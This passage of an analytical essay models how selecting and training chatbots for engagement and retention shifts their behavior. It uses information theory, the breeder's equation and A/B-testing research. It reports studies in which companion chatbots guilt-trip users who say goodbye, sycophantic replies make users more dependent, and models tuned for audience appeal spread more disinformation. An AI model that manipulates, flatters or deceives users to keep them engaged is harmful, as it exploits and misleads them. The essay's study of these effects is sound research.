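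Within a single launch, the bits from each stage add up exactly. If engineers train 64 checkpoints, cut them to eight with offline tests, and pick one of the eight in an A/B test, they apply three bits at each stage and six in total. The offline tests select for engagement only to the extent that their scores favor it. At Meta the scores partly did, because the team used models of user behavior to compare versions.

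OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Five yes-or-no decisions carry at most five bits, and choosing one of eight candidates each time would carry at most 15. But an update often combined many small adjustments to the training process, which the company had tested separately. Suppose OpenAI considered 50 adjustments for each update and kept one in five. Those decisions would carry 36 bits per update, or about 180 a year. The company hasn't said how many adjustments it considered, or how many it judged by users' behavior instead of by offline tests.

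Faster testing raises the total again. Chai reportedly deployed more than 100 models a week. If it had kept the best of each week's hundred, it would have applied 6.6 bits a week, or about 345 a year. Kohavi and colleagues report that Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. At no more than one bit each, those tests could apply up to 100,000 bits a year, spread across all of Microsoft's products.

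A year of selection probably applies between five and a few hundred bits to a chatbot. The low estimate counts only final launches and leaves out most of the discarded candidates. The high estimate assumes that every discarded candidate lost because of engagement, which is unlikely at a company that also tests for accuracy, safety and cost.

### How many bits reinforcement learning takes in

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), written with John Schulman, estimates that reinforcement learning puts about one bit of information into a model per episode, where an episode is one attempt at a task followed by a reward. The company needed this estimate to predict how few weights could be trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

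The argument starts from the policy gradient. In the company's version, the update from one episode is a direction in weight space multiplied by the advantage, a number that shows how much better the reward was than expected. Developers can compute the direction before they see any reward, so it contains no information about what the reward favors. All of that information has to come through the advantage. If G is the update, R is the unknown reward function, and the advantage A can take B distinguishable values, then

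$$I(G; R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

Here I is the information that the update carries about the reward function, given the training so far, and H is entropy. With two possible values, success and failure, the limit is one bit, however many weights the model has. With 16 possible values, it would be four bits.

A pass/fail reward therefore works just like a pass/fail launch gate. If the model succeeds at 20% of its attempts, each attempt carries 0.72 bits on average, and if it always fails, it learns nothing.

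The difference is the number of verdicts. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 math problems 32 times each, for a total of about 320,000 episodes and at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million episodes.

The math experiments fit the estimate. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a LoRA with only 3 million extra weights learned as well as full fine-tuning. That doesn't establish the figure of one bit, since 3 million weights can hold several million bits. Thinking Machines also warns that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A model trained to predict what it will observe, for example, could learn much more from each episode.

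The same reasoning applies to engagement. At one bit per example, the run in which Han and colleagues trained Meta AI to earn hearts could have taken in over a million bits. Most of those bits can't have been about users, though, because the rewards came from a reward model that was trained on a million replies to predict hearts. If hearts were as rare in that data as in normal use, about one in a thousand, each reply carried only 0.011 bits about what earns a heart, and the million replies carried about 11,000 bits. Training against the reward model for longer can't add information about users beyond what those replies contained.

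Fine-tuning on chosen replies similarly gives a model many bits to imitate but few about what users like. Ordinary text contains around one bit per token, so a 300-token reply gives the model up to about 300 bits to imitate. If developers picked that reply as the best of four, their choice added at most two bits about what users like, and the rest describe what the model would have written anyway.

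Even 11,000 bits is many times what a chatbot's launch process applies in a year, so on this count the forum post is right.

### Bits over policies and bits over replies

The comparison can still mislead, because neither total shows how much behavior changes. Suppose a company has two variants that are equally good except that one flatters the user in 60% of conversations and the other in 10%. Choosing between them takes at most one bit. But the KL divergence of the first from the second, counting only whether a conversation contains flattery, is

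$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 1.08 \text{ bits}$$

That is 1.08 bits per conversation. If the conversations are independent, the divergence over 1,000 of them is about 1,080 bits, and it keeps growing as long as people use the chatbot.

This kind of divergence measures how much evidence a conversation gives about which variant produced it. Someone who reads transcripts from the flattering variant without knowing their source gains 1.08 bits of evidence per conversation on average. Ten conversations typically give odds of well over a thousand to one in favor of the flattering variant, so the two variants are easy to tell apart.

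Both numbers are right because they measure the change from different starting points. Before the decision, each variant had a 50% chance of becoming the chatbot everyone uses. Compared with that starting point, launching the flattering variant can at most double the probability of any set of transcripts, a change of one bit, even over a million conversations. Compared with the other variant, its behavior differs by 1.08 bits in every conversation. Training or prompt-writing had already created that difference before the launch decision.

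Bits over policies measure how much a process narrows down which policy the company ends up with, while bits over replies measure how differently two policies behave. You can infer very little about the second from the first. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky's essay, it takes only one bit to correctly set a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.

One bit of selection can also leave behavior unchanged. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them. A company that kept the higher scorer would have applied one bit of selection over policies without changing its chatbot's replies.

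A fair comparison between selection and training has to measure both in the same kind of bit. Bits over replies work for either method, because they measure how far a chatbot's replies have moved from what they were before, however the change was made. By the KL formula, Chai's choice among four replies could move each reply by at most 0.92 bits, or up to 18 bits over a conversation with 20 replies. Developers who use reinforcement learning often limit the same quantity by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model's replies drift from those of the original. Beirami and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which best-of-n sampling gained at least as much as reinforcement learning for the same amount of drift.

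The two kinds of bit differed greatly when Meta trained the variants in its hearts experiment. The aggressive variant's extra goodbyes amount to a divergence from the baseline of only about 0.025 bits per reply, although the training run could have absorbed over a million bits. The full divergence was larger because the variant changed in other ways too, but two hand-written system prompts can easily differ by more than 0.025 bits in how often they produce a farewell. Once the three variants existed, choosing among them took at most 1.6 bits. Launching the aggressive variant would have introduced all of its behaviors, including those nobody had measured.

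## How far selection can move a behavior

If the candidate models that keep more users also tend to flatter more, a company that selects for retention will get more flattery too. How much more depends on how strongly the company selects, how well its test measures retention, how closely flattery is correlated with retention, and how much the candidates differ in flattery. Animal breeders worked out how to combine these quantities long ago, because breeding sheep for weight could also change their fleeces.

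### The breeder's equation

Suppose a farmer breeds only from sheep that weigh 4 kilograms more than the flock's average. Their lambs will usually grow up heavier than average too, but by less than 4 kilograms, because some of the parents owed their weight to good grazing and not to their genes. The breeder's equation gives the lambs' expected advantage:

$$R = h^2 S$$

S is the parents' advantage in weight, and R is the advantage their lambs have. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in weight due to genetic effects that parents reliably pass on. With a heritability of 0.25, the lambs' advantage is one kilogram.

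A launch test works in much the same way. A candidate may have the highest measured retention partly because its replies bring people back and partly because it happened to get loyal users. Only the first part lasts after the launch. For a choice among finished candidates, the equation is easier to use in this form:

$$\Delta T = i \, a \, \sigma_T$$

Here T is true retention and σ_T is its standard deviation among the candidates. The selection intensity i is how far the winner's measured score is above the candidates' average, in standard deviations of the measured scores. If the scores are normally distributed, i averages 0.56 for the best of two, 1.42 for the best of eight and 2.51 for the best of 100. The accuracy a is the correlation between measured and true retention, which equals the square root of the heritability.

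When selection on one trait changes another, breeders call the change a correlated response. For a behavior B, such as flattery, it is

$$\Delta B = i \, a \, r \, \sigma_B$$

where r is the correlation between the behavior and true retention across the candidates, and σ_B is the behavior's spread among them. The winner's measured score is i standard deviations above average. Its true retention is therefore about i × a standard deviations above average, and its level of the behavior about i × a × r.

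Suppose a company tests eight candidates whose true retention has a spread of 0.5 percentage points, and the test measures each one with a standard error of 0.3 points. The measured scores then have a spread of √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58 points, and the accuracy is 0.5/0.58, or 0.86. If the correlation r is 0.4, the expected changes are

$$\Delta T = 1.42 \times 0.86 \times 0.5 \approx 0.61 \text{ points}$$

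$$\Delta B = 1.42 \times 0.86 \times 0.4 \approx 0.49 \text{ standard deviations}$$

When retention is near 40%, a test needs about 27,000 users per candidate to reach a standard error of 0.3 points. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger tests.

| Users per candidate | Standard error | Accuracy | Gain in true retention | Shift in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.55 points | 0.31 | 0.22 points | 0.17 SD |
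| 10,000 | 0.49 points | 0.71 | 0.51 points | 0.41 SD |
| 27,000 | 0.30 points | 0.86 | 0.61 points | 0.49 SD |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.99 | 0.71 points | 0.57 SD |

Enlarging a test beyond 27,000 users adds little. Adding candidates doesn't help much either, since going from eight to 100 less than doubles the selection intensity.

Whether a shift of half a standard deviation matters depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose the behavior is making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, and the average candidate does it in 20% of goodbyes. If the standard deviation among candidates is 10 percentage points, the winner will do it in about 25% of goodbyes. If it is one point, the winner will do it in 20.5%, a difference nobody will notice. These figures are averages over many launches. In about three launches out of ten, the winner would show less of the behavior than the average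 candidate, because chance still has a large effect when the correlation is only 0.4.

One way the correlation can arise is that the behavior directly raises retention. If a chatbot that always used guilt would retain 2 percentage points more users than one that never did, a spread of 10 points in guilt would create a spread of 0.2 points in retention, which is 40% of the total spread of 0.5. If nothing else connects guilt with retention, r is 0.4. The winner's gain of 0.61 points is real, but its extra guilt accounts for only about 0.1 points of it, and its other advantages account for the remaining 0.5.

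The correlation can also arise without any such effect. Later checkpoints in a training run may both solve more problems and flatter more. If users stay because the model solves more problems, selecting on retention would increase flattery even if flattery had no effect on retention. If r is negative because users dislike the behavior and leave, the same launch rule reduces the behavior.

The formula for ΔB assumes bell curves, or at least straight-line relationships, and test noise unrelated to the behavior. An equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology doesn't need these assumptions. Applied to a launch decision, the expected shift in the behavior equals the covariance between each candidate's level of the behavior and its chance of winning, divided by the average chance of winning. Price's equation is exact, but it needs the chances of winning as an input, whereas the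 breeder's equation predicts them from the quality of the test.

### A limit that doesn't need the correlation

A company rarely knows r for a behavior it hasn't thought of measuring. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that works without it. Their subject was analysts who run many analyses on the same data and report the most striking result. They wanted to know how far such a choice could push the reported value away from the truth, and they found that the limit depends on how much information the choice carries about the noise in the data. The same inequality applies if the varying quantity is a behavior and the choice is a launch:

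$$\left| \mathbb{E}[B_{\text{winner}}] - \mu \right| \le \sigma \sqrt{2I}$$

In this formula, μ is the average level of the behavior that the engineers' methods produce, and I is the information, in nats, that the winner's identity carries about the candidates' behavior. σ describes how much the behavior varies, and for a bell curve it is the standard deviation.

A choice between two candidates conveys at most one bit of information, or 0.69 nats, so it can shift a behavior by at most 1.18 standard deviations. For the best of eight, the limit is 2.04. If the candidates followed a bell curve, a company that picked directly for the behavior would get an average shift of 1.42 from eight candidates, so the bound is loose when there are few candidates. Russo and Zou note that it becomes tight as the number grows.

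The limit is also lower when the choice is based on a score only weakly correlated with the behavior. In the earlier example, that correlation is 0.86 × 0.4, or 0.34. For bell curves, the strong data processing inequality limits the information about the behavior to the square of the correlation times the information in the choice. This comes to 0.24 nats instead of 2.08, which lowers the bound to 0.70 standard deviations. The expected shift in that example was 0.49 standard deviations.

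Companies often use retention only to draw up a shortlist. Russo and Zou show that if the winner is chosen at random from the top m₀ of m candidates, the limit is σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)), which is 1.67 standard deviations for the top two of eight. For normal distributions, the selection intensity is 1.14, compared with 1.42 when the top candidate always wins. A company that uses retention to pick two finalists and then chooses between them on cost therefore still gets 80% of the shift in behavior that it would get by choosing on retention alone.

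The bound grows with the square root of the information, so quadrupling the information only doubles the bound. A training run that takes in thousands of times more information than a launch process therefore need not change behavior thousands of times more.

### Lucky winners and rare large effects

In the example with eight candidates, the winner's measured retention beats the average by 1.42 × 0.58, or 0.83 points, but its true retention beats it by only 0.61. The other 0.22 points are luck, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse. Measurement error probably helped the candidate with the highest score, so its score will probably fall when someone measures it again.

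Statistically significant results from small tests exaggerate the true effect most. Kohavi and colleagues examined a published A/B test, covering 919 visits, in which rounding a website's square buttons seemed to raise clicks by 55%. They repeated it on three large sites with more than seven million users in total, and the increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. The combined increase was 0.21%, which they could not distinguish from zero. They calculate that if the true effect were 2%, a statistically significant gain in a test as small as the original would overstate it about 28-fold on average.

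Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* shows that the curse also affects how companies such as Amazon credit their teams. Adding up the measured gains from the features that teams launched can significantly overstate what the teams achieved. Shrinking each estimate toward the average of many tests corrects for this, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to the method. In the eight-candidate example, multiplying the winner's lead of 0.83 by the heritability, which is 0.86² or about 0.74, brings it back to 0.61.

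For user-influencing behavior such as flattery, the winner's curse makes a bad trade look better than it is. A team can measure flattery quite precisely by running thousands of test prompts, but it estimates the retention gain from one noisy experiment. If it accepts a little more flattery in exchange for a measured retention gain of 0.83 points, it gets the full increase in flattery but, on average, a retention gain of only 0.61 points.

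It may also be wrong to assume that the candidates follow a bell curve. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analyzed 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most changes had almost no effect, but a few had large ones. The middle half of the measured effects lay within a range of 0.036%, while the largest was 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations from the mean. The researchers estimated that the true effects have a fat-tailed distribution with infinite variance. With such a distribution, the spread used in the breeder's equation does not converge to a fixed value as more experiments are added.

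The best way to search depends on the tails of the distribution of effects. When the tails are thin, a company should test a few promising ideas on many users. When they are fat enough, it should test every idea it has on fewer users, because the rare big successes bring most of the gains and show up even in a small test. A chatbot variant that made people unusually attached to it would be such an outlier. A small test would detect it, and launching it could shift behavior by far more than half a standard deviation.

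That possibility depends on whether chatbot variants resemble changes to Bing, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a mature search engine to newer products. Chai's results are consistent with large differences between variants, since its best reward model raised retention more than twice as much as its worst.

At Bing, by contrast, long-run engagement was nearly impossible to select on because nearly all the variation in measured effects was noise. For one of the study's two long-run engagement metrics, the measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.158% and an average standard error of 0.158%. For the other, the figures were 0.083% and 0.092%. The accuracy was therefore close to zero for both, compared with nearly 0.9 for the search-success metric. Bing's engineers considered the long-run metrics more important but made most launch decisions on short-run ones.

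### Which behaviors bring people back

To measure r directly, a company would have to measure retention for many candidates and count the behavior in each one's replies. Outside researchers have mostly run narrower studies that vary one behavior, hold the rest of the chatbot fixed, and look at how people react. These studies estimate the behavior's own effect on a metric, which is one source of the correlation.

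De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They first audited six apps, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now," and two of them classified the reply. PolyBuzz used guilt, neediness or similar tactics to try to keep the user in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never did.

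These figures have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If one company's candidates differed as much as the six apps do, the shift of 0.49 standard deviations in the earlier example would add 11 points to the rate of manipulative farewells. Checkpoints from a single company probably differ much less. The audit also shows no simple link between selection and manipulation. Chai has the best-documented history of selecting for engagement among these apps, yet it had the lowest rate of the five that manipulated users. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the tactics came from training, prompts or something else.

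To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange with the same manipulative replies, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to quit.

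| Chatbot's answer to a goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

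All five tactics increased the number of messages and the time spent, so a company selecting on either measure would favor each of them over a plain goodbye. But three of them, the arm-grabbing, the complaint and the pleading, also made people significantly more inclined to quit. If people act on those intentions, selecting for retention would disfavor these three. Much of the extra activity also didn't come from enjoyment. In three-quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing, they said again that they were leaving.

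The hint about one more thing is harder to remove through selection, because it produced by far the most messages and no measurable increase in intent to quit. The best predictor of a wish to quit was whether people felt manipulated, and people seem less likely to notice the manipulation when they are curious. A launch process based on retention might remove the crude tactics and keep the ones people don't notice. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

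The evidence that manipulation lowers long-term use is weaker than the evidence that it prolongs a session. The quitting scores measure only stated intentions about a fictional app after a single exchange. In the second experiment, the researchers also replaced the first experiment's kind farewell with a curt one, "Okay. That's all for now," which may have raised the baseline for quitting and hidden a small increase from the subtler tactics. Chai's live tests showed that longer conversations don't always go with higher retention, but they didn't count manipulative replies.

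Flattery and agreement may have a better chance of raising retention, because people like them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophancy, defined there as excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the instructions in the 2025 preprint, one version treated the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

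People who talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.8 to 1.0 points when people instead read replies to imagined conflicts.

This suggests that sycophancy and retention are positively correlated, but probably less strongly than the 13% implies. The experiment compared a chatbot that always approves with one that always condemns, without a neutral version, so some of the gap may come from people's dislike of being criticized. Real candidate models would differ less than these two. If one sided with users 10 percentage points more often than another, and the effect scaled in proportion, the difference would be only 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. A person's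 rating right after a chat may also be a poor predictor of whether they open the app four weeks later, when they might have learned how the advice worked out.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied deception instead, using language models as the audience. Two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to check the results for false claims and other harms.

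With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time, while misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five kinds of harm. In the tenth, Llama's social media posts won slightly more often, but disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

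This was gradient training, but the choice between two versions is selection, and it helps show the direction of the correlation between audience preference and deception. If audiences preferred deceptive posts, a model trained on the winners would become more deceptive, which seems to have happened in most cases but not all. Audience preference can't explain all of the increase, because Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under the first method, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while their win rate barely changed. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing may by itself make it less accurate.

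El and Zou also checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain wasn't limited to the simulated audience. But neither audience received the product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A buyer who got a case made of something else might not return to the shop, and a one-time choice between two pitches can't measure that. The experiment supports a positive correlation between deception and immediate appeal, but doesn't show how deception affects retention.

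### What selection can't create

Selection can only choose a behavior that some candidate already has. If a share p of the models that a company's methods produce show the behavior, the chance that at least one of n independent candidates shows it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share of models with the behavior | 8 candidates | 27 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
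| 1% | 7.7% | 24% | 63% |
| 10% | 57% | 94% | almost 100% |

If each candidate model has a 1% chance of showing a behavior, a company would need 69 candidates for an even chance that at least one shows it, and more if some candidates are near copies of each other.

A candidate with the behavior also has to win the test. Suppose exactly one of eight candidates has the behavior, and the behavior raises retention by 0.5 percentage points. In a test like the earlier example, that candidate wins about one time in three, compared with one in eight if the behavior had no effect. If each candidate has a 1% chance of having the behavior, the chance of launching a model with it is a little under 3%. If the company always launched such a model when it had one, the chance would still be only 7.7%. Choosing the best of n candidates can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most n, so a rare behavior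 usually stays rare after one launch.

With many candidates, though, selection can shift a rare behavior by several standard deviations. If 1% of models beg the user to stay in every conversation and the rest never do, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Choosing a begging model whenever there is one among 100 candidates raises the chance of launching one from 1% to 63%, a shift of more than six standard deviations. This is consistent with Russo and Zou's bound, because the σ in that bound is about 33 points for such a lopsided behavior, rather than 10.

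The behaviors that worry people are usually more common than this. Five of the six companion apps produced manipulative farewells after four exchanges. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery and guilt-tripping, so a company doesn't need hundreds of candidates to find these behaviors.

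Selection also can't change the rate of a behavior if every candidate shows it equally often. If all eight candidates side with the user in 51% of such disputes, launching any of them leaves the rate at 51%, even if agreement brings people back. If the rates run from 45% to 57%, the winner can't exceed 57%, however much a higher rate would improve retention. To go further, the company needs new candidates, and the most direct way to get them is to change the training or the system prompt. In an afternoon, an engineer could add one sentence telling the chatbot to be warmer, which could widen the range more than a dozen near-identical checkpoints would.

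## Why retention is easier to select on than to train on

A company could train a model directly on retention, with a reward of 1 for each user still active after 28 days and 0 for each who isn't. But Meta trained its chatbots on quicker signals such as hearts, Slingshot AI used a prediction of whether the user would return, and Chai measured actual retention only in A/B tests. The reason is probably statistical, because the features that make retention hard to measure reduce the reliability of a gradient estimate far more than that of a comparison between two finished models.

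### One outcome for 200 replies

Retention takes weeks to measure. At the five-hour pace of Cursor's live training, a model would be updated more than 130 times before the first 28-day result came in. The policy gradient assumes that the current model wrote the replies, but these would come from older versions. Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to conversations that the new model is more likely to produce, but the correction is multiplied for each reply. If the new model is 5% more likely to write each of 200 replies, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so a few users can dominate the estimate.

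Each user also supplies only one retention outcome, staying or leaving, even if they receive 200 replies in four weeks and could react to every one.

Whether a user keeps returning depends mostly on things unrelated to the model. A student stops using a chatbot when exams end, and an office worker stops when an employer buys a rival product. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at Kuaishou, a short-video app. News events and weekends affect how soon people return, and very active users come back quickly whatever the app shows them.

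Even if the model did persuade someone to stay, developers would have to work out which of the 200 replies deserved the credit. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring how a single recommendation affects months of listening to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Credit is also hard to define because the value of one action can depend on later actions. For example, suggesting a podcast may be valuable only if the app suggests it again later.

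### Why the noise hurts a gradient more

Suppose a chatbot decides at random, with even odds, whether to end each reply with a friendly remark. A user receives T replies in 28 days, and each remark raises the chance that the user stays by a small amount δ. Let xₜ be 1 if reply t contains the remark and 0 if it doesn't. If R is 1 for a user who stays and 0 for one who leaves, and p is average retention, one user's contribution to the policy gradient is

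$$\hat{g} = (R - p)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The average of this quantity is Tδ/4, which is the signal. Its standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)T/4), which is the noise.

Suppose each user gets 200 replies, retention is 50%, and always adding the remark changes retention by 0.5 percentage points compared with never adding it. At the usual statistical standards, detecting that effect from the gradient takes about 64 million users. An A/B test that adds the remark to every reply for one group and to none for the other takes about 320,000, or 200 times fewer.

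In this example the ratio always equals the number of replies. The two groups in the A/B test differ by 200 remarks per user. In gradient training, every user gets about 100 remarks, give or take seven, so any estimate of the effect on retention has to rely on those small random differences.

Gradient training has a compensating advantage, because the same 64 million users also provide an estimate for every other habit that varies from reply to reply. Studying 200 unrelated habits in separate A/B tests would take just as many users in total. But a launch test doesn't have to separate the habits. It compares two whole candidates that may differ in hundreds of ways and measures the combined effect of those differences on retention.

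A company could also avoid the factor of 200 by using evolution strategies, giving each user one slightly altered copy of the model for all four weeks. Retention would still be noisy because it also depends on the rest of the user's life, and such small alterations would have little effect on it.

### What an A/B test of retention needs

A launch test needs one average retention figure for each candidate model. Random assignment spreads outside influences on retention, such as exams and holidays, evenly across the groups, so the company can attribute a difference in retention to the candidate as a whole. Waiting for the retention data doesn't distort the result, because the candidate doesn't change during the test.

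The number of users that each candidate needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where d is the difference in retention that the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and asking for an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The table applies the rule at 50% retention to a company that can spare 10 million users for tests.

| Difference to detect | Users per candidate | Candidates that 10 million users allow |
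|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40,000 | 250 |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 | 62 |
| 0.1 points | 4,000,000 | 2 |

A large product can therefore measure retention well, but only for a few candidates if the differences between them are small. A 28-day metric also allows at most 13 rounds a year if each round starts from the previous winner. Choosing one of eight candidates per round gives 3 bits of selection, or at most 39 bits a year. By comparison, Meta's training run on hearts took roughly 10,000 steps.

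Running a test longer doesn't always make up for having too few users. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) found that the confidence interval for sessions per user at Bing barely narrowed as a test went on. New users kept entering the test, which reduced the noise, but the gap between heavy and light users also widened, and the two effects nearly canceled out. For a more precise answer, Bing had to add more users per day.

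One test can also affect the results of the next. After a 47-day experiment at Bing ended, the two groups kept behaving differently for about three weeks. In another case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and its use of Bing hadn't fully recovered three months later. A company that reuses the same groups for its next test can mistake these lingering differences for an effect of the new candidate, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reshuffling users for every experiment.

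Even 28 days may be too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who agreed that platforms care most about outcomes they can't observe in a test of normal length. On social media, for example, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

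If a chatbot's effect on retention grew at that rate along an exponential curve, it would reach about 15% of its final size after a week and 48% after 28 days. To detect a candidate that would eventually raise retention by 0.5 points, a test would then need about 700,000 users per group at day 28 and about seven million at day 7.

So launch tests usually select on a short-term measure of retention. The experts thought this was good enough for most decisions because effects seldom change direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that Netflix gains more from testing more ideas quickly than from measuring each one's long-term effect directly. But there is little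 public evidence on how effects develop over time, and companies tend to end a test early when its result is dramatic, so the long experiments are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only to say that they may have a similar problem.

### Why companies still want long-term metrics

A bug at Bing once gave the users in an experiment very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so Bing would have launched the bug if it had chosen changes by these two metrics. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were so bad.

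Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A good search engine should reduce queries per session, provided that people find their answer. The design of the test fixes the number of users. Bing made the remaining metric, sessions per user, a key part of its launch criterion because satisfied people should come back more often. In a later experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing deliberately worsened its results, and users gradually lost confidence and returned less.

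A chatbot can raise its message count by giving a confusing answer that takes three more messages to sort out. Return visits are a better guide to satisfaction, though people can also come back out of guilt.

Short-term engagement is still useful for predicting retention. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing the newest posts first. In 2020 experiments, mostly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Adding quality measures to the ranking often raises long-term retention further, although people tend to engage less with high-quality posts.

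This second benefit can take a long time to appear. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, so a 28-day test would probably have favored the feed without these measures. After two years, however, they were less active.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which a platform can optimize. The ranking formula uses predictions about single items, such as the chance of a click. Launch tests compare clicks, views and quality over one or two weeks. Over six to twelve months, teams compare users who got their new features with users who didn't, often on daily activity. The fourth level is company-wide goals, such as total daily users. Levels further from the model have longer time horizons, which fits the idea that long-term goals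 mostly affect the model through people's decisions about what to keep.

### Recommenders that learn from long-term outcomes

Kuaishou did train on return visits. Its existing models predict eight kinds of feedback for every video, such as watch time, likes and comments, and a ranking formula takes a weighted sum of these predictions. Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the weights for each request, aiming to shorten the time until the user next opened the app.

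Much of their method deals with delay and noise. They divided each return time by the return time predicted for that session, so the system got no special credit when a habitual user came back within the hour. They trained separate policies for very active and less active users, gave less weight to data from outdated versions of the policy, and added watch time and interactions as a quicker reward.

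A live test compared this system with the cross-entropy method, which searches for good weights by trying many settings and concentrating on the best. After about 100 days, the trained system had 0.45% more app openings, 0.2% more daily users and 0.053% higher next-day retention. Gradient training therefore beat a form of selection on a task very close to retention, so companies can train on retention as well as select on it.

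But the task was much easier than training a chatbot on 28-day retention. The policy chose eight numbers instead of writing text, and its reward usually arrived within hours or days, many times per user. The full method also relied on quicker rewards and other aids, which provided about half of its gain over the cross-entropy method in a simulation. The average return time was 2.04 days with the cross-entropy method, 1.96 with training on return time alone, and 1.89 with the full method.

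At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to 60 days later. Total podcast listening was too noisy to learn this from. They later showed this with data from a live test of their new method, in which each user received a single recommendation. Even with about 2.6 million samples, they couldn't distinguish the new policy from the old one by total listening over the next 60 days, although the policies' long-term results differed greatly.

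The team made the problem tractable by asking only whether people returned to the recommended podcast. It scored each podcast as

$$\text{chance of a first listen} \times (1 + \text{expected later days of listening})$$

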